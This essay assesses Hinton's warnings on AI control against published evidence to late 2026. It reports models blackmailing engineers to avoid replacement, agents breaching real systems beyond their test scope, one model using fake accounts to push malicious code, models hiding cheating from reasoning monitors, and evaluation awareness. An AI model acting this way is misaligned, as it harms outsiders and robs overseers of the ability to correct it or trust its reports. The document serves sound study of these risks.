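This conclusion holds even if disaster is unlikely, as long as there is a serious chance of losing control and nobody could undo the harm. An engineer who can't say whether a dam will hold has reason enough not to fill it, even if it would probably be fine. Deciding when someone has solved the problem is harder. Wood does not report Hinton proposing a test or saying who would judge the result.

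Hinton said that people are estimating the size of the risk from instinct rather than evidence. He put it well above 1 per cent and well below 99 per cent, and said nobody knows what figure to give. He had been saying something similar for months. *Are we creating alien beings?*, dig.watch's account of an earlier talk, quotes him as saying there is "no really good way to estimate any of them", apparently about the various risks of AI.

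The interviewer asked how a superintelligent system could do irreparable harm. Hinton mentioned engineered viruses, mass manipulation, and attacks on banking, power and water systems, but said there were too many routes to list and that listing them missed the point. The task is to make sure that such a system never wants to cause harm. Governments could stockpile vaccines and harden power grids, but a system much cleverer than its defenders could look for a route they had not thought of. Fortune (2026) reported that Hinton made a related complaint in a New York talk in May, when he said AI companies had begun to talk openly about superintelligence but were still not asking what kind of beings they were creating.

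Hinton's answer addresses loss of control better than misuse. An AI system with no wish to hurt anyone might still help someone design a virus if its developers had trained it mainly to be obedient. Knowing how AI could cause harm still helps to prevent misuse, because developers have to decide which requests their models should refuse.

Wood quotes Hinton directly only once, on what models have already done in safety tests: "We've seen them threatening to blackmail people if they're turned off." Hinton added that models had developed deception. The blackmail example was another he had used before. In the talk that dig.watch covered, he said nobody had trained the model to blackmail anyone and that it had picked up the idea from text on the internet.

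Hinton's choice of example is slightly surprising. Amodei based his essay on two recent developments, AI that speeds up AI research and the July attack on Hugging Face. Wood does not report Hinton mentioning either. Hinton seems to have reached a similar conclusion from evidence he already had.

He did take up both themes within a month, when he spoke for 55 minutes to Nayeema Raza on the podcast Smart Girl Dumb Questions on 6 October. In 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese write-up of the conversation, he warns that there may be only a year or two left to prepare if models keep improving quickly and start helping to develop their successors. He also describes systems that find ways around the limits set for them.

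### The same warning a week earlier

Hinton had said much the same thing before Amodei published his call. In early September he issued a statement supporting a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom. The Daily Mail reported it, and ИноСМИ published a Russian translation on 7 September, *"Крестный отец ИИ" выступил с пугающим прогнозом* (2026). Hinton said it would be extremely reckless to develop superintelligence now, when scientists do not agree on whether people can control it and develop it safely. He added that losing control of an AI more intelligent than people could be catastrophic and could even lead to human extinction.

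The bill was due to go before Parliament the next day, four days before Amodei's essay, so the essay can't have caused Hinton to take this view. His statement also closely matches the prohibition he had signed in October 2025, which made scientific consensus a condition for going ahead. In April 2026, he told a conference in Geneva that it was still unclear whether humanity could coexist with superintelligent AI, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (2026).

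ControlAI, the nonprofit that drafted Sobel's bill, argues on its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, that people can prevent the risk of extinction by prohibiting superintelligence. The group did not seek a ban on all AI, and in the statement that ИноСМИ carried, it praised specialised systems that help science and medicine. It also said that more than 135 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that legislators in the United States were also seeking a ban.

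A British ban would do little by itself to stop American or Chinese companies from building superintelligence elsewhere, but it would matter to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported on 15 September that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but that the government did not think a ban was the right approach.

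Amodei's position had changed more than Hinton's over the same period. According to Semafor's summary of his January essay, Amodei wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In September he still wanted to stay ahead of autocracies, but he now thought the leading companies were moving too fast.

For the first time, Hinton approved of a call to slow down the models that companies were already developing. His statement on the British bill was about superintelligence, and in earlier interviews he had mostly talked about whether anyone could stop AI altogether. In the October podcast, according to 虎嗅网, he repeated his forecast that AI would not really stop, and said people should not refuse to use it because of the risks. He could still welcome a slowdown, since Amodei was not proposing to stop AI.

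### How far Hinton agreed with Amodei

Both men think AI is improving faster than people are learning to control it, and both want developers to hold something back, but they disagree about what.

| | Amodei's September essay | Hinton's September statements |
|---|---|---|
| What developers should do | Improve frontier models more slowly | Not build AI more intelligent than people until they can control it |
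| What would end the restriction | No end date; safety work has to keep up | A solution to the control problem |
| Main evidence | AI that speeds up AI research; the Hugging Face attack | Blackmail and deception in safety tests |
| Who should act | Companies first, with government support, then governments together | The British government, by passing a ban |

The difference would matter most if the extra time produced no solution. Suppose the leading companies gain two years by slowing down, and researchers learn a great deal about why agents cheat but still can't tell whether a model more intelligent than they are would let them switch it off. On Hinton's view, nobody should build that model. Amodei asks companies to take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. The two men agree if "adequate" means as long as it takes.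 But if it means a reasonable effort that evaluators can check, a company could do everything Amodei asks and still go ahead with a model that nobody can show is safe.

Amodei's essay can be read either way. He hopes that a year or two of extra work would greatly reduce the risk, which falls short of what Hinton asks for. But he also doubts whether companies should pursue AI that builds AI at all, which is fairly close to Hinton's position on one route to superintelligence.

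Waiting for a solution also poses a practical problem. Amodei thinks researchers can learn about dangerous behaviour only from models capable of it. Hinton's rule is compatible with this as long as researchers can learn what they need to know about models that exceed human intelligence by studying models that fall short of it. If some dangers appear only in the more intelligent models, nobody could study them directly without building what Hinton says would be foolish to build. Amodei's approach allows researchers to learn along the way, but it carries more risk.

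They also talk about the odds differently. In his November essay, Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He said the risk depends on choices, such as how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. Hinton's claim that nobody knows the odds does not contradict this, since people can know that slowing down reduces a risk without knowing how large the risk is. But his claim makes it harder to accept that one or two more years would *greatly* reduce the risk. To say how much a delay would help, someone would need a rough idea of how hard the problem is, and Hinton thinks nobody has one.

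### The parts of the plan he did not discuss

Wood summarises Amodei's three steps but does not report Hinton commenting on any of them. Hinton may have discussed them on air, but the published account supports only the claim that he backed Amodei's warning and the general idea of slowing down. That is not enough to cite the interview as an endorsement of the whole plan.

Hinton's other remarks give some idea of what he might think of the first step, which is to place outside evaluators permanently inside the companies. In October, he argued for something that would be stricter in one way. 虎嗅网 reported that he had recently attended a closed briefing for US senators and liked the idea, raised there, of treating frontier AI like a new medicine. A drug company has to gather evidence, submit to independent assessment and satisfy a regulator before it can sell a drug. Hinton thought AI companies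 should move towards the same standard, so that developers would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

A regulator of that kind could keep a model off the market, which Amodei's evaluators could not do by themselves. But approval before release would not cover models a company keeps to itself, like the one that led the Hugging Face attack, so evaluators inside the company would still be useful. So Hinton's support for one idea is no reason to think he opposes the other.

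There is less evidence of Hinton's view on the second step, an agreement between companies to limit their rate of progress. He has often complained about the race between them, and an agreement would ease it, but he does not discuss limits on the rate of progress or waivers from antitrust law in the accounts of his September and October interviews. The third step is coordination with China and other authoritarian states, and nothing in Wood's report suggests that Hinton had changed his mixed view from 2025.

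Hinton's goodwill towards Anthropic seems to have lasted. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, an article of 20 November, Kennedy (2026) wrote that Hinton was pleased the company was warning about the dangers of its own technology. This fits Wood's account of the radio interview, in which Hinton also praised the warning.

### Do most experts expect this within a decade?

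Hinton's claim about expert opinion is in principle his easiest to check, because researchers have surveyed experts on nearly the same question. A decade from the interview is September 2036. Wood does not report which experts Hinton had in mind.

The claim is defensible if it refers to the heads of leading AI companies. In January 2026 Amodei argued that powerful, world-transforming AI could be two years away, and that AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything", Semafor reported. Some prominent safety researchers also expect very capable systems soon. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, spoke alongside Hinton in Toronto in November and saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*. But the views of a few well-known people don't show what most experts think. Company leaders know things about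 their unreleased models that others don't, but they also have a reason to impress investors.

The best-known large survey gave a later date. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast, published in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. On those figures, the researchers as a group thought AI would probably not reach this level by 2036.

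That survey is now a poor guide to what experts think. Its respondents answered before companies had agents that could work for days without help, and before the faster progress that METR measured at Anthropic. The 50 per cent date was already 13 years earlier than the 2060 date from a similar survey the year before. If it has moved forward by another 11 years since 2023, Hinton is right, and the developments in AI since then make a shift of that size quite plausible.

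The wording of the question also makes a big difference. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines that could fully take over every occupation, rather than every task, the 50 per cent date was 2116, which is 69 years later. A machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, so the gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled forecast. "Exceeding human intelligence", the phrase in Wood's account, is vaguer than either question, and an expert could reasonably expect it much sooner than full automation, which also involves physical work.

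Hinton was probably right about the direction of expert opinion, but the 2023 survey does not support his claim about "most experts". His argument would still hold if he were wrong about the majority. Even a one in three chance of such systems by 2036 would be a good reason to start work on the control problem now, since solving it might take just as long. A later date would weaken the case for slowing down immediately more than it would weaken his rule about superintelligence, because that rule depends on whether people can control such a system, not on when someone can build it.

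## The evidence on whether AI can be kept under control, 2025 to December 2026

Hinton also claimed that nobody knows whether people could control AI more intelligent than themselves. This is harder to check than his claim about expert forecasts, because nobody has such a system to test. Researchers have studied existing models in much more detail since 2025, with some encouraging results, but they have not fully answered even the easier question of whether companies can control the AI they have now. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, wrote on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that alignment "is not solved" and that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

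### The blackmail study

The blackmail that Hinton mentioned on the radio comes from research that Anthropic published in 2025. It first appeared in the system card for Claude 4, Anthropic's report on its new models' abilities and risks. Willison quoted the set-up in *Agentic Misalignment*. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

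Anthropic's later and larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, tested 16 leading models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each model worked in a simulated company, where it could read emails and act without asking anyone. The researchers then threatened the model's goals or its continued existence. VentureBeat reported that models blackmailed people, leaked defence blueprints and, in the most extreme scenarios, did things that could have led to someone's death.

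The highest blackmail rate was 96 per cent. Three models resorted to blackmail far less often, according to *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini make things up more than the company's earlier reasoning models, so Anthropic adapted the scenario for them. o3 then resorted to blackmail 9 per cent of the time and o4-mini 1 per cent. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so only in a custom scenario, 12 per cent of the time. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to consider the company's safety rules before they answer, which may explain their low rates. If so, a developer's training method makes a large difference to how a model behaves under pressure, though the change of scenario makes the comparison rough.

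Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had designed the scenarios so that a model could reach its goal only by doing harm. They added that models generally preferred ethical options when any were available, and that they knew of no real-world case of a model behaving like this. A sceptic could also argue that the models were just completing a familiar story, because an email about an affair next to one about a shutdown strongly hints at blackmail. Hinton himself thinks the model got the idea from text on the internet.

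The researchers replied that the behaviour was too consistent across different companies' models to be "a quirk of any particular company's approach" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). They thought it pointed to a more fundamental risk from language models that act as agents, and concluded that existing safety training did not reliably prevent it.

It probably doesn't matter much whether the models were acting out a story, since an agent with access to a real email account would still send the email. Contrived tests are also normal in safety work. Car makers drive cars into walls to learn what happens in a crash, not to estimate how often people crash. The 96 per cent figure is for a model with no other option, so it doesn't measure how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use.

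Hinton took the result as an example of his argument about sub-goals. In July 2025 he told the journalist Nicholas Thompson, in the conversation that dig.watch transcribed, that a model would resist a shutdown because it could not finish its task once it was turned off. The study gives this some support, because the models resorted to blackmail without being trained to. That also counts against the view, which Thompson attributed to the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, that developers would have to design bad intentions into a model. But Anthropic had supplied the goal, the threat and the compromising emails, so the study is weaker evidence about what models do when nobody has set up such a situation.

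### Real incidents and later tests

By the summer of 2026, AI agents had misbehaved seriously outside invented scenarios. OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems four times. All four incidents happened during hacking tests that the same outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given Claude access to the open internet.

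Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, and found it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. It found nothing else as severe. Such cases therefore seem rare, although many of those transcripts presumably gave the model no chance to reach a real system, and the search relied on one of Anthropic's models to check the behaviour of others.

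AISI's July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5 was more troubling. AISI gave the model a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, as was its usual practice at the time, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

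In about one run in five, the model did something like attacking outsiders, though nobody had designed this exercise to tempt it to. But AISI had removed the model's safeguards and asked it to hack something, so the rate in everyday use should be far lower.

XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic and AISI had both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. Newer models have behaved better. If that improvement is real, it counts against the idea that models inevitably behave worse as they become more capable.

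Progress has been uneven, though. Anthropic found misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it monitored from Mythos 5.1, a later version, and in those cases the model was trying to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. But the company found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed task instructions to assert something it knew to be false.

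A very low rate can still mean many incidents. If a company handles 100 million responses a day, one in 10,000 is 10,000 a day. Companies also tend to give a model more freedom as it becomes more reliable. Anthropic reported in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* that an earlier Mythos model had reached "unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment", and that its staff had therefore used it more widely and often supervised it less closely. On the rare occasions when it failed, it sometimes took reckless measures to complete a difficult task, which Anthropic found "quite concerning". Companies may therefore lose some of the safety they gain from better behaviour when they give models more to do.

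### When misbehaviour becomes harder to see

A model can score better because it has stopped misbehaving or because it now misbehaves in ways the test does not count. Google found an example of the latter in one of its own training runs.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers read it for signs of cheating. If a company penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not mentioning it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), examined a small training run in which the penalty had applied to the written reasoning. During the run, language about cheating became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of cheating cases in which the model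 did not mention the cheating rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less, when it was cheating somewhat more. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the scoring, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model.

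UK AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argued that AI's capabilities have grown faster than people's ability to detect loss of control.

### Models that suspect a test

A capable model can also detect the features that led critics to call the blackmail study contrived. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. If a model behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, its developers can learn little from a good score about how the model will behave in real work.

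Suspicion of this sort is now very common. In 96 per cent of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

A model that considers whether it is in a test has not necessarily decided that it is, and it may behave the same way whatever it decides. But the 96 per cent figure makes it hard to tell whether considering the possibility changes the model's behaviour. The simplest check would be to compare runs in which the model considered it with runs in which it didn't, but at that rate only about 4 runs in every 100 would be in the second group, and those few might be unusual in other ways.

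Anthropic has tried to look inside the model for a link between suspicion of being tested and behaviour. An investigator used interpretability tools on transcripts from its behavioural audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had privately treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of the size or direction of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

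A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse rather than better. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's July exercise in simulation to find out why the model had attacked real people. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated characters in the exercise. A model that believes nobody is real may do things it would not do otherwise, which is dangerous because the belief can be wrong, as it was in July.

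Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often went ahead with attacks that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people. This makes it hard to believe that the model honestly mistook the attacks for simulations. It may have been making an excuse, although this is hard to tell from its written reasoning. Other companies' models showed a similar but weaker pattern. The researchers recommended that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

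Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, the dispute is over whether improved training made the difference or the newer models detected that they were being evaluated. This disagreement may matter more to Hinton's case than any of the percentages, because a developer and a government institute had both studied the same incident in depth and still could not agree on whether the later models were safer.

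Tests are still worth running because they can reveal problems, even when a good result is ambiguous. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 after it fell short in alignment tests. Researchers could learn more from good results by making tests harder to distinguish from real work, or by suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested and checking whether its behaviour gets worse. Amodei wants more time for this kind of work.

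### From present models to superintelligence

Even if researchers did all this and found that Mythos 5.2 really was much safer than Mythos 5, Hinton's question would still be open, because he was talking about AI more intelligent than people.

A weak AI system's good behaviour is hard to interpret, because a model with no chance of taking control gains nothing by trying, whatever its goals are. It may behave well because its goals are harmless or because it correctly estimates that it would fail. Hinton made this point to Thompson by describing someone who keeps a very cute tiger cub. Watching it play is a pleasure, he said, but "you better worry a lot about what happens when it grows up".

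People may also lose the ability to correct mistakes. After each of the incidents of 2026, the companies could still investigate, retrain the model and switch it off. In the week of his radio interview, Hinton told CNN that a kill switch for AI would not hold up in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). If he is right, developers will eventually be unable to learn from failures as they do now. Testing a superintelligent system would also be less useful, because people might not understand its actions well enough to judge them, and it might recognise every test.

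There is also a reasonable case that safety methods will keep working as models improve. Companies will probably build many models between Mythos 5.2 and superintelligence, each somewhat more capable than the last, and can check at every stage whether their methods still work. The causes of misbehaviour may also stay the same. If agents cheat because training rewards them for high scores, better training tasks should help with more capable agents too. Developers can also use earlier models they have reason to trust when examining new ones, as Anthropic did when it had Claude review millions of transcripts.

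Treating the blackmail study as a warning about superintelligence assumes that results from weaker models carry over to stronger ones to some extent. Anyone who assumes this should also give some weight to the better behaviour of newer models. The good behaviour deserves less weight than the misbehaviour, however, because a weak model may behave well for reasons that disappear when it becomes stronger.

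Whether the gradual approach works depends mainly on what happens the first time a safety method fails. If people can see the failure and still fix it, steady progress from one model to the next could achieve a lot. If a system becomes able to hide its behaviour and resist correction before anyone notices, the evidence from earlier models will have been falsely reassuring. Faster progress makes the second outcome more likely because each model differs more from the last and there is less time to study it. This is a better argument for pacing than the blackmail study.

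Hinton's claim is therefore correct about superintelligence, as far as anyone can tell from published tests, but it would be too strong as a description of present models. Researchers know that these models sometimes act against their developers' wishes in serious ways, and that how often they do so varies greatly with training. They do not know how much of the recent improvement would hold outside tests.

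### AI that cares about people

Hinton's preferred way to make sure a superintelligent system never wants to harm people is to build AI that cares for them as a mother cares for her child. This idea is often described as giving AI "maternal instincts".

Hinton made the case again on 20 October 2026 at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reported that he compared a more capable AI system to a parent and people to its dependent child. "So we should make them so they really care about us," he told The Telegraph there. "And if we don't do that, we're toast."

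The comparison is attractive because motherhood is one of the few familiar cases in which a more capable being reliably looks after a less capable one. A small child cannot force its mother to do anything, yet most mothers protect their children and often give up a great deal for them. Hinton had already suggested in July 2025 that countries should set up international institutes to work out how to train benevolent AI. He also wanted the most powerful systems to be benevolent so that they could control harmful ones that other people built.

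In a more recent interview, Hinton said that if he could give a superintelligent system that could keep improving itself only one moral instruction, with priority over everything else, it would be "Be nice to people", according to 快科技's *AI教父辛顿公开反驳黄仁勋* (2026). He was answering a hypothetical question and did not offer this as a full safety plan. An instruction is also weaker than a disposition to care. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic already tells the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks somebody is testing it, but the company still found that suspicion of a test shaped a choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts.

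At Starmus, Hinton questioned whether his own proposal would work, because a protective disposition that developers gave an AI might not last if the system could change its own code. Unlike a mother, who can't easily change her feelings for her child, a superintelligent system might be able to rewrite anything about itself.

A partial answer is that a system that truly cared about people would have a reason to keep that care, since it could foresee that people would suffer without it. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children, even if it made their lives easier. But this protects only against changes that the system makes on purpose and understands. If AI systems repeatedly build their own successors, the care could weaken by accident. If each new version had a 99 per cent chance of keeping it intact, the chance of it surviving 100 versions would be about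 37 per cent.

Even if the trait lasted, people would depend on developers having got it right. Parents constantly overrule their children for good reasons, and some still do long after the children have grown up. A system that cared about people but misjudged what was good for them might restrict them in the same way, and they would have no means of correcting it. "Nice" is just as open to interpretation, because people disagree about what they want and being nice to one group can mean being unkind to another.

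The July incident also suggests that a system's care for people protects only those it recognises as people. Mythos 5 attacked a real developer while reasoning that its targets were part of a simulation. A system with a strong disposition to protect people could do the same if it persuaded itself that nobody real would get hurt.

Developers would also need a way to check whether they had succeeded. A system that cared about people might behave identically in every test to one that pretended to care until nobody could switch it off. Researchers would probably need better interpretability methods than they have now to tell the two apart.

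## Estimates of the odds of disaster and Hinton's dispute with Jensen Huang

A person's *odds of disaster* are the probability they give for AI causing human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Hinton said on Australian radio that people estimate these odds from instinct rather than evidence. He has given his own estimates since 2023, and in September 2026 Jensen Huang attacked one of them. Huang was then chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips run much of the AI industry.

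### Hinton's own figures

Hinton's best-known estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, but he and journalists have used it for several outcomes.

| Date | Figure | Outcome | Time span reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 10 per cent | Catastrophe for humanity | None |
| December 2024 | 10 to 20 per cent | Human extinction | 30 years |
| April 2025 | 10 to 20 per cent | AI takes control from people | None |
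| July 2025 | 20 per cent | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years |
| May 2026 | 10 to 20 per cent | Human extinction | 30 years |
| Early September 2026 | About 10 per cent | Human extinction | None |
| 13 October 2026 | 10 to 20 per cent | Human extinction | "Coming decades" |
| 21 October 2026 | 1 per cent | AI "will destroy us" | None |

The 2023 figure comes from a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which adds that Hinton raised his estimate a year later. In December 2024 he told BBC Radio 4 that the chance was 10 to 20 per cent. Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024) opens its report of that interview by mentioning extinction within three decades, but it gives the figure as the chance of "catastrophic consequences", which could mean something short of extinction.

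In April 2025 he gave CBS the same range for AI taking control. If he thinks AI might take over and leave people alive, his figure for a takeover ought to be higher than his figure for extinction. His estimates for different periods aren't quite consistent either. According to dig.watch, he told Nicholas Thompson there was a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, and the chance over 30 years can't be lower than that.

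These mismatches mean little, because Hinton has never presented the numbers as calculations. He told Thompson they were "all just gut feelings" and called his estimate a "wild guess" on CBS. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he used the second phrase again on CNN in August 2026. On 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, Business Insider reported him as saying that 10 per cent seemed a not unreasonable estimate for extinction, but that nobody really knew how to produce a sensible one. 凤凰网 carried both the estimate and the caveat, while most headlines about him include only the estimate.

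The 1 per cent figure is harder to explain. It appears in the headline of an El País interview by Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, in which Hinton also says he is not a doomer. Eight days earlier, the Guardian had published his views alongside the usual estimate of 10 to 20 per cent. A tenfold drop so quickly would be surprising, so he was more likely answering a different question, perhaps about a shorter period, or giving the bottom of his range.

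He had given that range on CBS, where he said the probability that AI becomes much smarter than people and takes over was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%". Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, quotes him adding that pretty much all the experts could agree on that. He said much the same on Australian radio. The range is wide, but it excludes people who are sure that AI will be fine and people who are sure that it won't. Some experts fall outside it. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun has long dismissed the danger of a takeover, and a group of very good forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%.

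### What surveys and forecasting studies have found

In a 2023 survey for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace and colleagues also asked AI researchers to estimate the odds of disaster. They randomly assigned respondents different wordings of the question.

| What the question asked about | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species | 5 per cent | 16 per cent |
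| The same, within the next 100 years | 5 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome | 10 per cent | 19 per cent |

The last question describes a narrower event than the first, because AI systems that nobody can control are only one way that AI advances could wipe out humanity. AI could also help someone build a weapon, for instance. The answer to the last question should therefore be the same or lower, but the median was twice as high. Mentioning loss of control presumably made disaster seem more likely by reminding respondents of a way it could happen. This suggests that they didn't have a settled probability in mind.

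The means are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, so Hinton's figure is fairly ordinary among people who publish on AI. About two-thirds of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to something as bad as extinction. Only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and researchers who find the subject important may have been more willing to answer.

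A 2022 forecasting tournament produced much lower numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, recruited 80 experts on various risks and 89 *superforecasters*, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. They spent months making forecasts, explaining them to each other and revising them, and could win money for persuading others. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

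The tournament also asked about a lesser disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimates were 12 per cent among the AI experts and about 2 per cent among the superforecasters, at least four times each group's estimate for extinction. The difference between the groups was even larger, with the AI experts' estimate for extinction about eight times that of the superforecasters.

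Months of argument did little to bring the two groups together. The institute then paid 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical to spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that afterwards the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was still 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. But when the researchers asked about a wider set of extremely bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40 and 30 per cent. The disagreement was apparently more about how soon AI could become so powerful than about whether such power would be dangerous.

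In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts against what had happened. In 2022 the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. This is modest evidence against the superforecasters' low odds of extinction, which depended partly on expecting slow progress. They could still be right that AI won't kill everyone even though they underestimated how quickly it would learn mathematics.

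Another 2025 study suggests that some experts have not thought much about the arguments they are implicitly judging. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Of these, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea behind Hinton's sub-goals argument. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may go looking for them.

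The same difficulty affects estimates from inside the companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who backed Jacob Coxon's warning with a figure of more than 10 per cent, knew far more than most people about how frontier models behave. But he had also chosen to work on AI safety, which people who think the danger is negligible rarely do. Outsiders avoid that bias but know less, so no choice of respondents gets rid of both problems.

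The studies support Hinton's claim that experts are guessing. The estimates range from a fraction of 1 per cent to well above 10 per cent, shift when a few words in the question change, and hardly converge even after long discussion. They are still educated guesses, and on narrower questions, such as how fast AI will improve, it is possible to find out whose guesses were better.

### A probability for something that has never happened

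An insurer can estimate how likely a driver is to crash because millions of other people drive. The share of them who crash in a year is a *base rate*, and the insurer can adjust it for the driver's age and record. There is no base rate for superintelligence, because nobody has built it. Humanity's survival so far is not much of a guide either, since people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived.

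Estimates based on comparisons depend on which comparison one picks. Someone who thinks of AI as one more powerful technology will arrive at a low number, because electricity, aircraft and even nuclear weapons have not wiped people out. Someone who thinks of it as a more intelligent species may arrive at a high one after considering what people have done to other large animals. Hinton favours the second comparison, which is why he keeps talking about tiger cubs and alien beings. Data on crashes or extinctions cannot settle which comparison is better.

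A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is usually understood as a measure of how strongly someone believes it will happen. Suppose a person is offered two bets with the same prize. They win the first if AI causes a catastrophe by 2056, and the second if they draw a red ball from a bag of 100 balls. If they would find the bets equally attractive when 10 of the balls are red, their probability for the catastrophe is 10 per cent. Because the number describes a belief, and not necessarily anything in the AI systems themselves, two well-informed people can give different figures without either making a mistake in arithmetic.

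Some beliefs of this kind are still better than others. They can contradict each other, as the answers to the AI Impacts survey did when researchers as a group rated a narrower event as more likely than a broader one that included it. Experience can also count against them. If a weather forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on 200 days, it should rain on about 20 of them. Extinction can't be tested this way, because it happens at most once and nobody would be left afterwards to check the forecast. Thirty good years would not refute Hinton's 10 per cent estimate either, since on his figure they were nine times as likely as disaster.

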